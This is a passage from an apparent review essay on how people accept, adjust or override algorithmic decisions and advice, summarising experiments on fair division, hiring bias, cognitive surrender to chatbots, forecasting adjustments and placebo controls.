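The receiver may have treated the score as a measure of fairness, or may not have wanted to look greedy after someone had pointed out the giver's loss. If the second explanation is right, the incident is slight evidence for the reluctance to upset other people. In either case, the screen showed the giver's loss in exact figures, while the reasons for the gift came up only in conversation.

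### What the study could not separate

The study had no comparison interface, so nobody knows whether 22 percent is low for this kind of task. Groups using a grid without scores might have changed more results, or they might have changed fewer because some people needed the scores to find an alternative. The evidence for the binding effect comes from what people said in interviews.

Every group also went through the phases in the same order. Lee and colleagues introduced adjustment and discussion between the same two surveys, so the higher ratings could come from being able to move items, from talking to the other members, or from both. Talking clearly mattered to many people, since 45 said that discussion gave them a deeper understanding of others' preferences and 26 valued having their views acknowledged. A follow-up study could let some groups adjust the result without talking, let others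 talk without adjusting it, and give a third set neither option.

Participants also made a private version of the division before the discussion. Comparing those versions with the final result would show how many people wanted a change their group did not make, but Lee and colleagues report only the share of groups that changed the outcome.

The stakes were low, and each group made only one decision. Participants who left the algorithm's allocation of a five-dollar chocolate bar unchanged may not have cared enough to argue, and might behave differently over a welfare payment. But the low stakes also make the binding effect more striking, because participants had little reason to fear blame for a mistake.

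### What happened when groups divided things by talking

Earlier experiments suggest that discussion could account for much of the rise in fairness ratings. In *Algorithmic Mediation in Group Decisions*, Lee and Baykal (2017) first asked 55 people to use Spliddit to divide rent, chores, snacks or credit for a game. Participants could not change the result. Thirty percent rated the fairness of their own outcome at 4 or lower out of 7, and 36 percent rated the group's outcome that low.

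A second experiment directly compared the algorithm with discussion. The 103 participants divided kitchen chores, such as washing dishes and mopping the floor, and then did them. Groups that talked the division through rated their own outcomes 6.0 on average, compared with 4.76 for groups that used Spliddit. In the 2019 study, people's average rating of their own shares also reached about 6.0 after they had talked. The tasks differed too much for a strict comparison, but the similar figure fits the idea that talking caused much of the increase in the 2019 ratings.

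People in the discussion groups often made compromises that Spliddit could not record. One participant saw that nobody was likely to volunteer for the dishes, judged that they wouldn't take long, and did them himself. Another participant, in the Spliddit experiment, wanted to know why others preferred certain options so that he could adjust his own share. The algorithm assumed that people wanted as much as possible for themselves, and it received their points but not their reasons.

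But discussion also puts pressure on people. Lee and Baykal found that people who usually had more influence in groups rated discussion as noticeably fairer to the group than the algorithm, while people with less influence rated the two about the same. Fourteen participants assumed that others were satisfied because those people had accepted their tasks. But one participant had kept quiet while the others chose, then picked from what was left. In the Spliddit experiment, some people valued the website because it let them state their preferences without embarrassment.

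Lee and Baykal suggested using an algorithm's result as the starting point for a discussion, but warned that it could become a biased anchor. Two years later, Lee and colleagues tried this, and some participants found it hard to move away from the algorithm's numbers.

### Would less exact displays help?

Lee and colleagues proposed, but did not test, replacing the numbers with something vaguer, such as circles of different sizes. People would still see whether a change made someone better or worse off, but might pay less attention to a difference of 50 points out of 1,000. The researchers had considered abstract symbols when designing the grid, but chose exact values because people who saw the symbols wanted to know the numbers behind them. Users may therefore ask for a display that later makes them reluctant to change anything.

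Later experiments have tested related displays, but they have not compared circles with numbers for people who want to change an allocation. In five studies of consumers, Kim, Giroux and Lee (2021) found that people trusted information from AI more, and rated the recommended products more highly, when the figures were precise. Vaguer displays might therefore reduce a score's influence, but they could also make people trust good advice less.

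Exact figures can help when they indicate how likely a system is to be right. *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that showing the AI's confidence helped people follow correct suggestions and reject incorrect ones. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), a study of breast cancer diagnosis, had less favourable results. Low confidence made users less likely to agree with the AI, but high confidence slightly reduced their performance, probably because they relied on the AI too much. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) recommends that designers who must show confidence consider categories people already understand. A Spliddit score, by contrast, measures how much someone values her share and does not indicate whether the division is right.

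*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) describes a field experiment at a selective US university whose admissions officers saw a coarse score, from 1 to 10, beside each application. Two similarly accurate models gave different scores to more than 70 percent of applicants, and the researchers randomly chose which model's score the officers saw. Across 19,545 applications, showing the higher score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission.

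The experiment does not show that the coarse scale was the reason, because no officers saw a more exact score for comparison. The officers also had essays and recommendation letters, and their job was to weigh these against the score. The members of Group 19 had a good reason for the gift too, but nothing on their screen indicated that it should count.

### A citizens' committee that kept the default

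The Kultur Komitee in Winterthur, Switzerland, faced a similar choice with far more money at stake. On this committee, randomly selected residents decide which cultural projects receive funding. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (Yang and Bachmann, 2025) describes the committee's 2024 meeting, where 35 residents chose among 56 shortlisted projects. The committee awarded 381,500 Swiss francs.

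An algorithm called the Method of Equal Shares allocated part of the money. It gives each voter an equal part of the budget, which can only pay for projects that voter supported. Members could move a slider to change how much of the total budget the algorithm would allocate, and see at once which projects it would fund. They would allocate the rest through discussion. The organisers had set the default at an even split between the algorithm and discussion. Members considered alternatives but kept the default, and the algorithm allocated its half to 18 projects.

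The committee then split into small groups to discuss whether to veto any of the 18 projects or adjust their budgets. No group vetoed a project. Members proposed one cut, reducing the grant for an online events calendar from 18,000 to 9,000 francs.

Yang and Bachmann take the absence of vetoes as a sign of approval, and the survey provides some support for this. Sixty-two percent of respondents thought the algorithm's method was very fair, another 23 percent thought it was somewhat fair, and 81 percent wanted to keep the split between voting and discussion at 50:50. But people may also endorse an arrangement because they have just used it, and Yang and Bachmann acknowledge that the preset split could have created a default bias.

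Only seven of the 17 projects that members chose by discussion would have won funding if the online votes alone had decided how to spend that half of the budget. This is another reason for caution, because members departed from the votes when they built a list themselves but dropped nothing from the list that the algorithm had built from the votes. However, vetoing was the harder task, since it takes money away from a particular project, and the algorithm's 18 projects may have had stronger support.

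Yang and Bachmann suggest studying whether people decide differently without a preset split. Organisers could also randomly assign committees to a slider that starts at either 30 or 70 percent. If the committees' final choices stayed close to their starting points, the default would be influencing them, even if they said the result was fair.

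## Experiments on following wrong automated advice

The snack-sharing study could not show how many groups still thought the algorithm's division was wrong when they kept it. Experiments with individuals can come closer to measuring this, because researchers can record each person's own answer, give deliberately wrong advice and count how often people follow it.

As in that study, participants usually risk little by rejecting the advice, and rejecting it takes little effort. If they still follow advice they had reason to doubt, fear of blame and the effort of overriding are unlikely to explain why.

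### Answering before and after the advice

Disagreement is easiest to observe when people answer both before and after seeing the advice. In the *Adjust for Trust* experiments, each participant worked through 30 problems, such as whether three or four basic units of DNA encode a single amino acid. For each problem, they picked an answer and rated their confidence. They then saw the AI's answer, with a confidence figure such as 85 percent, and picked again. Finally, they learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI.

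People's first answers, given before they see the advice, help distinguish deference from mistakes they made on their own. Suppose an AI wrongly diagnoses pneumonia, and a doctor's final answer is also pneumonia. If she first answered bronchitis, she was either persuaded by the advice or gave in without being convinced. But if her first answer was already pneumonia, she made the mistake before seeing the advice. An experiment that recorded only final answers would count her as having followed the AI in both cases.

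In one version of the study, professional doctors diagnosed patients from their age, gender and symptoms. When their trust in the AI was high, they accepted 26 percent of its wrong diagnoses, compared with 8 percent when their trust was lower. They more often made the opposite mistake, rejecting 68 percent of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40 percent otherwise. The researchers recruited only 20 doctors for each condition, so these percentages are rough.

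Studies cited by McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that asking people for their own answer before showing them a recommendation may make them less likely to follow it. Experiments that do this may therefore underestimate how often people follow wrong advice in workplaces where the recommendation comes first.

In Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck's *Trust and Reliance on AI* (2024), participants made decisions for real money. They tended to follow advice they knew came from an AI even when it contradicted both their own assessment and the other information they had. This often left them worse off and affected other people too. Their situation was more like Beebe's than most experimental participants' is, because she also had evidence against the alert.

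### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little or no scrutiny. They tested for it using problems with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known problem of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

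In the first experiment, 359 people answered seven problems, and about two-thirds could consult ChatGPT in a chat window. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some problems and the tempting wrong answer, with a short explanation, to others. The model, GPT-4o, is now old, but the researchers controlled when it was wrong, so the results reflect how people treat a confident answer more than how accurate the model was.

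Participants opened the chatbot on just over half of the problems. When they opened it and it was wrong, they gave its answer 79.8 percent of the time. People who had access to the chatbot were more confident in their answers overall (77 out of 100, compared with 65 without it), although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

In another experiment, Shaw and Nave tested whether money and feedback would make people more careful. Some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after each problem whether they had been right. The table compares them with the control group and with the first experiment.

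| Group | Correct without AI | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Wrong advice rejected, if they opened the chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 20.2% |
| Later experiment, control group | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 20.0% |
| Later experiment, money and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 42.3% |

Money and feedback more than doubled the share of wrong advice that participants rejected. These participants also accepted correct advice slightly more often (92.2 percent, compared with 87.6 percent), so they were better at telling good advice from bad. However, they still followed most of the wrong advice.

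With money and feedback, accuracy without AI rose even more. In the control group, accuracy was about 12 percentage points lower when the AI was wrong than when participants had no AI. With money and feedback, the gap was about 19 points. The figures without AI come from a single problem per person, so the wider gap may be due to chance, but there is no sign that the harm from wrong advice shrank. Shaw and Nave always offered money and feedback together, so we can't tell which mattered more. Participants also got feedback within seconds, while few caseworkers learn that quickly whether a decision was right.

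Time pressure does not seem to explain the result. In another experiment with 485 participants, a 30-second limit made people less accurate. But when they opened the chat and the AI was wrong, they followed it about as often with the limit (72.3 percent) as without it (74.6 percent).

Shaw and Nave did not ask participants for their own answer first, so the 79.8 percent figure includes cases where participants would have been wrong anyway. In the first experiment, participants opened the chat on 52.8 percent of the problems where the AI was wrong and followed it on 79.8 percent of those, or about 42 percent of all such problems. They were 14.3 points less accurate on these problems than people without AI, so by a rough calculation, perhaps a third of the wrong answers they copied replaced a right answer. Even in those cases, some people may have opened the chat before working anything out.

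### Biased recommendations in hiring and lending

HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes how Wilson, Caliskan and colleagues tested whether people choosing job candidates would correct for a racially biased AI. In each of four rounds, participants chose three of five candidates to interview. Four were equally qualified, and details such as the name Gary O'Brien or a post as treasurer of an Asian student union signalled race. Participants had no AI advice in the first round. In later rounds they saw simulated recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased.

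According to *BiasLab* (2026), a paper on measuring bias in language models, people chose the candidates favoured by the AI up to 90 percent of the time. Without AI advice, they chose candidates from different groups at equal rates.

The choices participants made without AI make it unlikely that the recommendations just matched their existing preferences. But because four candidates had equal credentials, participants could follow a biased recommendation without picking anyone less qualified. The bias was visible only across many choices, so someone picking three names may have seen nothing to disagree with.

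*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, which recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. About a third had no AI, another third saw recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw recommendations from a "generic" AI that favoured men and, less strongly, Germans.

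The applicants were real people who had already done a task. In the hiring version, they had added up as many sets of numbers as they could in five minutes. In the lending version, they had received money to invest and decided how much of the proceeds to return to the lender. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

In a conference abstract, Gaudeul and colleagues report that the professionals followed the AI in 55 percent of cases, whether or not it was biased. Random choices would have matched its advice half the time. The professionals could also have agreed with the AI for their own reasons, since they saw the same information about income, education and interviews. The EU Policy Lab (2024), the centre's behavioural research group, therefore wrote that the professionals had largely ignored the advice.

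Even so, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) conclude in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* that the generic AI introduced a bias against women and led to discrimination against Italian applicants. Advice that changes only a few decisions can still harm a group if the changes always go against that group.

In the researchers' own checks, the generic AI predicted performance more accurately than the fair AI. About 91 percent of its predictions were correct, compared with 85 percent, so its advice was not wrong in the way that the advice from Shaw and Nave's chatbot was. A professional who wanted to earn more therefore had a reason to follow it, even if she thought it unfair. In later interviews and workshops with 13 volunteers, participants said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to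 override the AI. Making errors easier to detect would not help a recruiter who already knows that a recommendation is discriminatory but believes her employer wants her to follow it.

Gaudeul and colleagues asked the professionals beforehand which characteristics they preferred in an applicant, such as being male or having a high income. They did not ask them to choose between the applicants in each pair before seeing the AI's recommendation. The experiment can therefore show that the AI shifted choices on average, but not how often someone gave up a choice they had already made.

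### Naive advice weighting

People can act on a disagreement with an algorithm and still not go far enough. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2025), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, describe a habit they call naive advice weighting. A person averages her own estimate with the algorithm's, giving the algorithm the same weight every time, even when she knows something it doesn't:

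final estimate = w × algorithm's estimate + (1 − w) × own estimate

Here w is the same quantity as weight on advice, provided that she had formed her own estimate first.

Suppose a shop manager forecasts weekly sales of cold drinks. The algorithm works from past sales and is accurate in an ordinary week, while her own estimates run 20 too high. One week, a festival next door will add 80 sales. She knows about it, but the algorithm has no data on it. She gives the algorithm's forecast a weight of 0.5 in both the ordinary week and the festival week.

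| Week | Algorithm's estimate | Manager's estimate | Average of the two | Algorithm's estimate plus the festival | Actual sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100 | 120 | 110 | 100 | 100 |
| Festival | 100 | 200 | 150 | 180 | 180 |

In the ordinary week, averaging left the manager 10 too high, and she would have done better to accept the algorithm's forecast. In the festival week, averaging left her 30 too low, a bigger error than her own estimate would have produced. The ideal weight on the algorithm was 1 in the ordinary week and 0.2 in the festival week. Her constant weight of 0.5 meant that she overrode the algorithm too much in the ordinary week, when she had nothing to add, and too little in the festival week, when she did.

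A better method is to start from the algorithm's forecast and adjust it only for information the algorithm doesn't have. The forecaster would then add 80 in the festival week and nothing in the ordinary week, and both forecasts would be right.

In an online experiment by Balakrishnan and colleagues, people forecast demand for products. Participants could see an algorithm's predictions and sometimes had useful information that it lacked. They tended to give the algorithm's predictions a constant weight, which made their forecasts less accurate. They followed the algorithm too closely when their own information was valuable, and not closely enough when it wasn't.

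The manager has enough time and does not fear blame, but she may think that averaging her estimate with the algorithm's is the cautious choice. Averaging often does work well when neither source knows more than the other. Telling her that she is free to override the algorithm would not fix the problem, because she already does so every week without knowing which weeks call for it.

### Making people think before they accept

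Designers have tried to interrupt the habit of accepting automated advice. In an influential early experiment, reported in *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 percent of the time. In the other cases it failed to recognise that ingredient and suggested replacing a different one, a mistake people could notice if they looked carefully at the picture.

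The 199 participants each used two of several designs. The simpler designs showed the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately, and one version also noted when the AI was uncertain. The other designs added what the researchers call a cognitive forcing function, a step meant to make people think before they accept a suggestion. Depending on the design, participants had to click a button to see the suggestion, give their own answer first, or wait 30 seconds while the AI appeared to process the image. Some participants worked without AI.

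The table shows which ingredient people chose to replace when the AI was wrong.

| Design | Right ingredient | The AI's wrong ingredient | Another wrong ingredient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion and explanation shown at once | 8% | 64% | 27% |
| Thinking step added | 27% | 48% | 26% |

Thinking steps reduced over-reliance and more than tripled the share of right answers. But people without AI found the right ingredient 49 percent of the time on the same questions, so wrong advice still made people much less accurate, even with the thinking steps. The three kinds of thinking step did not differ significantly.

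The thinking steps made almost no difference to accuracy across all questions (57 percent, compared with 56 for the simpler designs). Participants did better when the AI was wrong, so the averages imply that they did worse when it was right, with accuracy falling from about 72 to 67 percent. A thinking step is therefore most useful where following a wrong recommendation does much more harm than rejecting a correct one.

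Participants found the designs with thinking steps more complex. People also tended to perform worse when the AI was wrong if they trusted the system more and wanted to use it often. An organisation that used a satisfaction survey to choose between these interfaces could easily pick the one that lets more errors through.

Buçinca and colleagues also measured need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, a thinking step helped people find the right ingredient more often, with success rising from 8 to 29 percent among high scorers and from 9 to 26 percent among low scorers. In the full task, which also required the best replacement, high scorers improved from 2 to 11 percent, while the change among low scorers, from 3 to 6 percent, could have been due to chance. An extra step may prompt almost anyone to look again, but some people will benefit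 from it more than others.

### Matching the intervention to the person's trust

Requiring the same thinking step of everyone will slow down people who are already too sceptical. *Adjust for Trust* tested a more selective approach, in which the AI gave reasons for its answer when a participant's trust was low and reasons why the answer might be wrong when trust was high. This reduced inappropriate reliance (accepting wrong advice or rejecting correct advice) by up to 38 percent and improved accuracy by up to 20 percent. Those are the best results across several tests, with 20 or 30 people in each condition. The approach also helped when a real language model gave the advice.

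The researchers also tried forced pauses, much as Buçinca and colleagues had. Pauses made participants less likely to accept wrong advice but no more likely to accept correct advice that they had been inclined to reject. This is probably because a pause gives people time to find flaws in advice but no new reason to accept advice they doubt.

This method requires a measure of how much the person trusts the system. Participants reported their trust after every problem, which would quickly become tiresome at work. When the researchers tried to infer trust from participants' behavior, the estimates were not accurate enough to identify when trust was very high or very low. Participants also learned the correct answer each time, so they could adjust their trust to the AI's record, whereas a judge who sets bail may wait months to learn how a case turned out, or never learn.

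### Showing people how a model works

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021) tested whether showing people a model's workings corrects misplaced trust. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Some saw how the model turned each feature of an apartment into a price, and others saw the same features without the workings. Those who saw the workings were worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes, which occurred on apartments with unusual features. The researchers thought the extra detail had probably overloaded them.

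Balakrishnan and colleagues had more success with a smaller disclosure. They told forecasters which information the algorithm used, but not how it worked, and the forecasts became more accurate. Accuracy improved further when the researchers steered forecasters towards using their private information only to adjust the algorithm's prediction.

The two results are compatible. From a list of inputs, the shop manager can see that the algorithm has no data on festivals, so she knows which week to override it. The model's full workings would give her more to read and still not include the festival. However, the tasks also differed in other ways, and no experiment described here has compared the two kinds of disclosure directly.

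### An AI that sometimes declines to advise

An algorithm that withholds some of its advice, as McLaughlin and Spiess proposed, may also change how people respond to the rest. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*.

The 455 participants made eight decisions about personal finance, such as choosing a credit card or allocating investments. They answered, saw the AI's response, and could then change their choice. In one group, the AI advised on every decision. In the other, participants read that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to help, and they saw "No advice available." on two of the first six decisions. The researchers compared how often people in each group switched to the AI's recommendation on the last two decisions, where everyone received advice.

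| How participants rated their own financial expertise | AI always advised | AI sometimes declined |
|---|---|---|
| Top 30 percent | 38.2% switched | 53.3% switched |
| Everyone else | 73.4% switched | 68.1% switched |

People who considered themselves experts became more willing to take an AI's advice when the AI did not always offer it. Everyone else became slightly less willing, but this change could have been due to chance. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the difference to mental effort, because confident people have to keep weighing the AI's advice against their own judgment and do less of this when it gives advice less often.

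The comparison group had another reason to grow tired of the AI. On two decisions where the other group saw no advice, the AI recommended one of two equally good options even if the participant had already chosen the other, so some participants received advice to change a good choice. Part of the difference between the groups may come from the other group not receiving this unhelpful advice, which real systems could avoid giving without declining to answer.

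The AI's advice was never wrong in this experiment, so participants had no mistakes to resist. If selective advice makes experts more receptive in general, they might also accept more of the errors that remain. The method is promising for a system that can identify the cases it handles poorly, but one that withholds advice in the wrong cases could gain unearned trust.

### When people have no answer of their own

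In many of these tasks, participants have little knowledge of their own to weigh against the advice. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) give an especially clear example in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people about tiny visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. They chose questions on which the AI's advice was almost always wrong, and they let participants decline to answer.

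Participants in the first experiment declined 36 percent of the time without AI and 6 percent with it. In a later experiment with 812 people, those without AI answered 28 percent of the questions correctly and reported an average confidence of about 30 out of 100. Those with AI answered 10 percent correctly and reported an average confidence of 76.

Financial incentives helped a little. When participants in that experiment gained 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, those with AI consulted it less and got 17 percent right, but they still declined to answer only 2 percent of the time. In another experiment, the researchers reminded participants of the stakes before every question. Those with AI declined to answer 8 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for those without it.

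These participants over-relied on the AI, but most of them did so because they had no belief of their own to act on, not because they were reluctant to override it. Someone who can't remember the colour of a uniform has no particular reason to reject the colour the AI suggests. Their mistake is failing to say that they don't know, and the remedy is to make that answer easy to give, since a clear way to override the AI wouldn't help them.

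The same caution applies to the other experiments. Some people who copied Shaw and Nave's chatbot had probably never solved the problem, and participants in the hiring experiment chose between equally qualified candidates. People had better grounds to disagree in the experiment with meal pictures, since the missed ingredient was on the plate, but half of the answers given without AI were still wrong.

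An experiment could test reluctance to override more directly by giving participants solid evidence that the algorithm lacks and asking them, after their final answer, what they privately believe. The experimenter could make the algorithm's answer the default, or have a supervisor review every override, and measure how many more people submit an answer they think is wrong.

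## Experiments on giving people options for change

Most of the interfaces in those experiments showed people advice and left them to come up with an alternative if they disagreed. Other researchers have given people a specific way to change an algorithm's result, such as a small correction, a slider or a standing rule, and compared them with people who had a different option or none.

These experiments mostly measured how willing people were to use an algorithm, or how satisfied they were with it, rather than how often they changed results they thought were wrong. A design can do well on one kind of measure and badly on the other.

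### Small adjustments to a forecast

In the manuscript of *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey tested whether people would use an imperfect algorithm if they could change its forecasts slightly. In a laboratory experiment, 288 participants predicted the percentile ranks of 20 real high school students on a standardised maths test. They saw nine facts about each student and could earn up to $5 for accuracy. They also had access to a statistical model and knew that its forecasts were off by 17.5 points on average.

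Some participants had to choose between using the model's forecasts unchanged and relying entirely on their own. A second group faced the same choice, but if they picked the model, they could move each of its forecasts by up to 10 points. A third group could replace 10 of the model's 20 forecasts with any number if they picked it. The remaining participants did not have to choose, and they could see every model forecast and use it as much as they wanted.

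Thirty-two percent of people chose the model when they couldn't change it, compared with about three-quarters when they could make either kind of limited change. Two online experiments gave similar results. One used the student task, and in the other, people ranked US states by number of airline passengers.

| Task and participants | What people could change | Chose the model | How much those who chose it changed, on average |
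|---|---|---|---|
| Student ranks, 288 in a laboratory | Nothing | 32% | – |
| | Each forecast, by up to 10 points | 76% | 4.71 points |
| | 10 of the 20 forecasts, by any amount | 73% | 8.54 forecasts |
| Airline passengers, 1,040 online | Nothing | 47% | – |
| | Each forecast, by up to 5 ranks | 75% | 1.83 ranks |
| | 10 of the 20 forecasts, by any amount | 77% | 7.44 forecasts |
| Student ranks, 816 online | Nothing | 47% | – |
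| | Each forecast, by up to 10 points | 71% | 5.00 points |
| | Each forecast, by up to 5 points | 71% | 2.61 points |
| | Each forecast, by up to 2 points | 68% | 1.33 points |

The size of the permitted change made almost no difference to how many people accepted the model. Of the people who could move its forecasts by only 2 points, 68 percent accepted it, and the gap between them and the people who could move forecasts by 10 points was small enough to be due to chance. Two points is very little for a model with an average error of 17.5. If the model put a student at 60 and her true rank was 80, a participant who suspected the mistake could raise the forecast only to 62, cutting the error from 20 to 18. According to the abstract of the published article (2018), people wanted some control over the forecast, but not necessarily more of it. Limits below 2 points or above 10 might still matter,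 since nobody tested them.

People also left much of their allowance unused. Those who could move forecasts by up to 10 points moved them by 5 on average. Those with a 2-point limit moved them by only 1.33, even though many people in the 10-point group evidently wanted changes larger than 2 points. People may have taken the limit as a guide to how large a reasonable change was.

Participants chose the model before they made a single forecast. The option to adjust therefore raised acceptance before anyone had used it.

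### When adjustments improve the forecast

In both experiments with student ranks, people who could adjust the model made smaller errors than people who could not, mainly because more of them chose the model, which forecast better than most participants did. In the airline experiment, the chance to replace 10 forecasts raised the share choosing the model from 47 to 77 percent, but this group was no more accurate than people who could not change any forecasts. Some participants replaced good forecasts with much worse ones, and those who turned the model down did especially badly on their own.

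Dietvorst and colleagues ran another online experiment, with 818 participants, to see what happens after people have used a model. Half had to use the model's numbers unchanged for their first ten forecasts. The others could adjust the numbers, either freely or by up to 10 points, and were more satisfied with the process. Everyone then learned how far off their forecasts had been. Only the people who had used the numbers unchanged became significantly less satisfied and less confident, even though their forecasts had been slightly more accurate.

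Participants could choose their method for the next ten forecasts. Most wanted to adjust the model, but 30 percent of those who had already been able to adjust it chose to use it unchanged, compared with 12 percent of those who had not.

These results are good for an organisation whose algorithm makes better decisions than its staff. They are less reassuring when a safeguard depends on people objecting to errors, because people who had some control became more tolerant of the model's mistakes. For example, a caseworker who could change any payment the software calculates by up to 2 percent might be happier using the software, but she couldn't correct a payment that was half what it should be.

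A limit on the size of changes may also rule out the most useful corrections. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Fildes and others in which experts adjusted forecasts at supply-chain companies. Large adjustments reduced errors, while many small ones were unnecessary. The shop manager in the earlier example, who knew about a festival that the algorithm had no data on, also needed to make one large correction. Letting her change a few forecasts by any amount would suit her better than letting her change all of them a little. Participants in the student and airline tasks had no such private knowledge, which may be why large changes did them little good.

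### Adjusting a model compared with seeing how it works

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with a different task and added an explanation of the model. Their 280 participants predicted how many bikes people would rent in a given hour, using the time, the type of day and the weather. Participants knew that the model was off by 80 bikes on average.

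When people could adjust the model's predictions by up to 50 bikes, 73.9 percent chose to rely on it, again more than when they could change nothing (51.1 percent). As in the earlier experiments, people chose before making their first prediction, and another group could use the predictions freely without having to choose.

About half of the participants also saw charts of how each factor, such as temperature, raised or lowered the model's prediction. Among participants who had to choose, 63.9 percent of those who saw the charts picked the model, compared with 60.2 percent of those who did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People who saw the charts also made slightly smaller errors, but that difference was not statistically significant either.

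The charts may still have a small effect. Bohlen and colleagues calculate that they would have needed 1,289 participants to detect an effect on accuracy as small as the one they observed. The researchers showed the charts before participants knew they would have to choose whether to use the model, and did not check whether anyone studied them. Explaining an individual prediction might also help more than showing charts of the model as a whole.

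Average errors were 128 bikes for people who could change nothing, 110 for those with the 50-bike limit and 100 for those who could use the model freely. The last two figures did not differ significantly. Of the 68 participants who beat the model, 67 had access to its predictions. Some may have been lucky over 20 predictions, but others probably spotted real mistakes. On average, though, people who could use the model freely did worse than its stated error of 80. Bohlen and colleagues also cite an article on a similar trade-off by Sele and Chugunova (2024). According to its title, putting a human in the loop increased the uptake of automated decisions but made them less accurate.

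### Control over how a model is built

All of these options are forms of outcome control, because people change a forecast that already exists. Cheng and Chouldechova (2023), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion: A Comparison between Process and Outcome Control*, tested whether influence at an earlier stage has the same effect. They recruited people on two crowdsourcing sites. Some could choose the training algorithm, the method a model uses to learn from past data, and others could change which factors the model used.

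Choosing the training algorithm made people more willing to use the model, but changing the factors did not. People with both process and outcome control were no more willing to use it than people with only one. Adding more controls therefore seems to do little to increase acceptance, much as allowing larger adjustments did little in the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues.

Cheng and Chouldechova also repeated the earlier test of outcome control and only partly replicated its result. They had reported difficulty with replication in a workshop paper, *The Challenges and Opportunities in Overcoming Algorithm Aversion in Human-AI Collaboration* (2022). Bohlen and colleagues have since found a clear effect, so the evidence still supports an effect of outcome control, but its size probably varies with the task and the participants.

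People may still benefit from correcting their own data, despite the finding about factors. Someone who drops temperature from a bike model has process control but cannot easily foresee how any prediction will change. A tenant who corrects her income on a housing application also has process control, but she is fixing an error she knows about and can tell which way the correction should move her ranking.

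### Contributing to a prediction without changing it

People may also trust a result more because they helped produce it. In *Mitigating knowledge imbalance in AI-advised decision-making through collaborative user involvement*, Gomez, Unberath and Huang (2023) asked 28 people to identify uncommon birds from photographs with the help of an AI. The participants knew very little about birds, and in a test beforehand they correctly named fewer than one of five on average.

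Everyone used three designs, with eight birds in each. In the simplest, they looked at a photograph and clicked a button to see the AI's suggestion. In another, they first had to describe at least three features of the bird, such as the colour of its wings. In the most collaborative design, the AI also recommended which features to describe. Participants then said whether they agreed with the suggestion.

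The descriptions did not affect the AI's suggestions. Gomez and colleagues had fixed the suggestions in advance and made 15 of the 24 correct, so that the AI would be equally accurate in every design. People still agreed with the AI more often when they had described the bird. They accepted 34 percent of suggestions in the simplest design, 50 percent when they chose what to describe, and 48 percent when the AI guided them.

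Participants did not become better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones. When they chose which features to describe, they agreed with 71 of 140 correct suggestions (51 percent) and 41 of 84 wrong ones (49 percent). With guidance from the AI, they agreed with 66 of the correct suggestions and 42 of the wrong ones, about half of each. Contributing made them less likely to reject good advice, but they also accepted more bad advice. This increase was statistically significant only for the guided design.

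Describing a bird requires looking carefully at the photograph, much as the thinking steps in Buçinca and colleagues' meal experiment encouraged participants to look carefully at the plate. Those participants could sometimes see the missed ingredient, but someone who knows nothing about birds can't check a suggested name even after studying the wing closely. The effort of describing the bird may have made participants feel that the suggestion was partly their own.

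The participants liked contributing. They rated both designs that asked for a description higher for teamwork, and 75 percent preferred the guided version for future use, even though it had not made them better at rejecting errors.

### Controls that do nothing

Designers can also give people controls that do not affect the result. Vaccaro and colleagues (2018), in *The Illusion of Control*, studied settings for social media feeds, where users can rarely verify what a setting does. In an interview study and an online study, people were more satisfied with their feed when it came with controls, whether or not the controls worked. They often took responsibility when the feed did not match their expectations, even if the control had produced random results. As in the snack-sharing study, this self-blame could make people less likely to complain about the system.

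Later work found a weaker effect. Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025), in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, showed Twitter feeds to 762 people from a representative panel of US adults. Some had no control, some had a working slider for post popularity, and others had a slider that shuffled the feed at random. The random slider raised satisfaction only slightly. A follow-up with 123 Twitter users found a similarly small effect.

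Hsu and colleagues considered four explanations for the effect. People might enjoy clicking, like a shuffled feed because it is more varied, or value having a control even if they never use it. Or they might expect the slider to improve the feed and then notice posts that seem to confirm this. Each explanation predicts a different pattern, and the results fitted only the last. Satisfaction rose among people who used a slider but not among those who only saw one.

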